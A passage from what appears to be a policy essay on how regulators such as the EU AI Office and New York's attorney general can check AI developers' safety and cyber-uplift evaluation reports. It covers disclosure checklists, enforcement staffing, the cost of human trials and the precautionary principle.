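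This last approach would cover academics, security vendors and campaigners as well as the large developers that the laws apply to. No AI law would have stopped the claim that AI drove 80.83% of ransomware attacks, but an agency with this policy would have asked how the researchers classified each attack before repeating the number. The policy takes little work, because the agency only has to read what it receives. Its main weakness is that agencies can make exceptions for results that suit them, so they should publish the list of items in advance and apply it to their own tests.

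### Who is able to check?

Kolt and colleagues say that a government body receiving safety reports needs secure information handling, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to act, and independence. No existing body is clearly strong in all four areas.

The EU's AI Office has the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. New York's $1 million fine would be a minor expense for such a company.

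Staffing is the AI Office's weak point. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100. They assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic-risk rules. With 15 companies, the evaluation unit would have two or three people per company to cover all four risks. That is enough to read reports and question them, but not to repeat many cyber-range tests.

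On 24 August the office sent AI providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to report that a developer left out an unfavourable test.

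New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Such a unit is well suited to proving that a company made a misleading statement, but judging whether a scaffold was too weak takes different skills. The UK's AISI has those skills but no regulation to enforce, so it depends on developers' cooperation.

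It could help to split enforcement between a regulator, which would obtain the material and impose penalties, and a technical institute or independent evaluator, which would check the test itself. The Code already requires developers to bring in qualified outside evaluators before release, unless the model is similarly safe to or safer than one already assessed, or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable.

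The Code also gives 20 business days as an example of an adequate period for most evaluations. SecureBio had only 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra. This was not necessarily a breach, because the figure is only an example and an evaluator that reuses its own tests needs less time. But it shows that a rule written as an example is hard to enforce.

After a model is released, the Code protects independent researchers who test it under the access rules. Developers may not retaliate against them for publishing, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. With these protections, outside checking depends less on the regulator's staff.

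### Would compulsory rules do more harm than good?

Models change faster than researchers can run trials, as RAND's retest with newer AI agents showed. A law that required a new human trial for every model would cause either long delays or many tiny trials that could detect almost nothing.

But most of the disclosures are facts that evaluators already know when a test ends, such as the number of attempts and the safeguards they switched off. Reporting them takes only hours. For the slower studies, regulators could require a dated result and a quick retest with the current model. The Code similarly requires developers to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's capabilities have not changed or another exception applies.

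Some evidence supports the complaint that checklists reward form over substance. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials with the researchers' original plans. The trials appeared in five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed the CONSORT checklist. In 58 of the trials, the researchers had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. An AI developer could likewise fill in every line of a form and still choose an easy baseline.

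Random inspection is the best remedy, because a developer that doesn't know which transcripts a checker will read has to keep all of them in order. Barnett and Thiergart propose that outside experts review the developer's justifications as well as its results. Even an unchecked form has some value, since a false entry is easier to prove than a vague omission. A developer that writes "none" on the form's line for the baseline has followed the rule, and readers can see that it has no grounds for claiming uplift.

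Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that a more basic problem remains, which is that developers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes classifying such choices publicly while leaving developers free to make them. That would suit uplift tests. For example, a developer could stop after ten failed attempts but would have to report that it chose ten and why.

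Cost is a serious obstacle for small research groups. A trial that can reliably detect a 10-percentage-point gain over a 20% baseline needs about 290 people per arm. At an assumed $40 an hour, paying all 580 participants for one eight-hour day would cost about $186,000, not counting staff or equipment. A university group may not have that much, but it is less than 0.04% of annual revenue for a company at New York's $500 million revenue threshold.

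The fair solution is to match the requirement to the claim. A small group that shows a model breaking into a test network can publish that result without a human trial, as long as it doesn't call the result uplift. Several groups could also share the cost of one control arm if they used the same tasks and recruited similar people at about the same time.

The Code lets small AI companies give less detail, but a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is, especially if anyone can download it. Small companies could reasonably be exempted from running expensive trials, but they should still have to disclose that they ran none.

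Evaluation is also a young science, and *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) warns that rigid standards could do harm by slowing the improvement of evaluations. It proposes a group of independent researchers within the EU's institutions to keep the standards current. The Code's drafters suggested regular reviews, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

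A rule that names a particular test would need review sooner than every two years. Models went from failing most of CyberGym in 2025 to nearly solving it in 2026, so a rule based on that benchmark would have become nearly useless before its first review. A disclosure rule can go two years without review, because the number of attempts, the baseline and the target's settings will matter for any future cyber test. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws, similarly favours mandatory transparency as the starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

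### Acting before the evidence is complete

The most serious objection is that a high standard of evidence could delay action on a real danger. If officials wait for a large trial before acting on any warning, attackers may have months to use a model that officials could have restricted. The Code expressly recognises the precautionary principle for systemic risks when the available data are not yet sufficient to assess them fully.

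The principle is easy to defend when precautions are cheap. Suppose that delaying a release by a month costs a developer $5 million, and that releasing a dangerous model would cause $500 million of damage that the delay would prevent. The delay is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds

$5 million / $500 million = 1%

One can believe that a chance is above 1% without a statistically significant result. But a more expensive delay requires a higher chance to justify it. If the delay cost $100 million because hospitals and security teams needed the model, the chance would have to exceed 20%.

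Deciding to act and making a factual claim therefore need different standards of evidence. In a hypothetical pilot study with 20 people per arm, four succeed with the AI and two without it. The gain is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −12 to +32.

| Statement or decision | Does the pilot support it? |
|---|---|
| "This model doubles attackers' chance of success" | No. The true gain could be zero or negative |
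| "This model gives attackers no material help" | No. The true gain could be about 30 points |
| Delay the release by a month and run a larger trial | Yes, if the delay is cheap compared with the possible harm |

The same disclosure rules should apply to the first two statements, because false alarms also do harm. A security team that spends its budget on an exaggerated AI threat has less for ordinary updates, and officials who have repeated a warning that proved unfounded may be slower to believe the next one. A company that sells protection against AI attacks also has as much reason to exaggerate the threat as a developer has to reassure people. Yet people who warn of danger often get the benefit of the doubt because they seem cautious, while developers who claim safety tend to attract suspicion.

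The thresholds for action can still differ. A regulator might temporarily restrict a model on a 5% chance of serious harm, yet require much stronger evidence before accepting a developer's claim that the model is safe enough to release without safeguards. Similarly, Barnett and Thiergart would have developers run evaluations even when the developers can't justify the underlying assumptions, but would not let them use the results to argue that a model is safe.

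Disclosure requirements need not delay a warning, because someone who discovers a danger can publish the same day, mark any missing items "not yet known", and give a date for completing them.

Outsiders sometimes cannot fill a gap because they lack access to the model or its logs. A rule that rejected their warnings for that reason would favour developers, who control that access. If the outsider records the request and the developer's refusal, the regulator can put the question to the developer instead.
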